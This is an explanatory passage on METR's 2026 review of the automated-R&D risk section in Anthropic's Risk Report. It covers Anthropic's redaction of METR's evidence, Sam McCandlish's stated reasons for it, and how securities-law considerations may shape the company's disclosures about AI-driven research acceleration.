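In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and it found that the public version of the August report understated how much AI research was speeding up. METR could compare the public and private versions only because Anthropic had let it see the private one.

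Anthropic then removed from METR's report most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the removal made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, and outsiders cannot tell how much each counted.

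Selling shares has led Anthropic to disclose some information but may discourage it from publishing more. Shortly before METR's report came out, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic AI-driven acceleration. But thezvi suggests that securities law could make it risky for Anthropic to publish perplexity figures like OpenAI's before its quiet period ends on 14 December, partly because investors might ask why the filing left them out.
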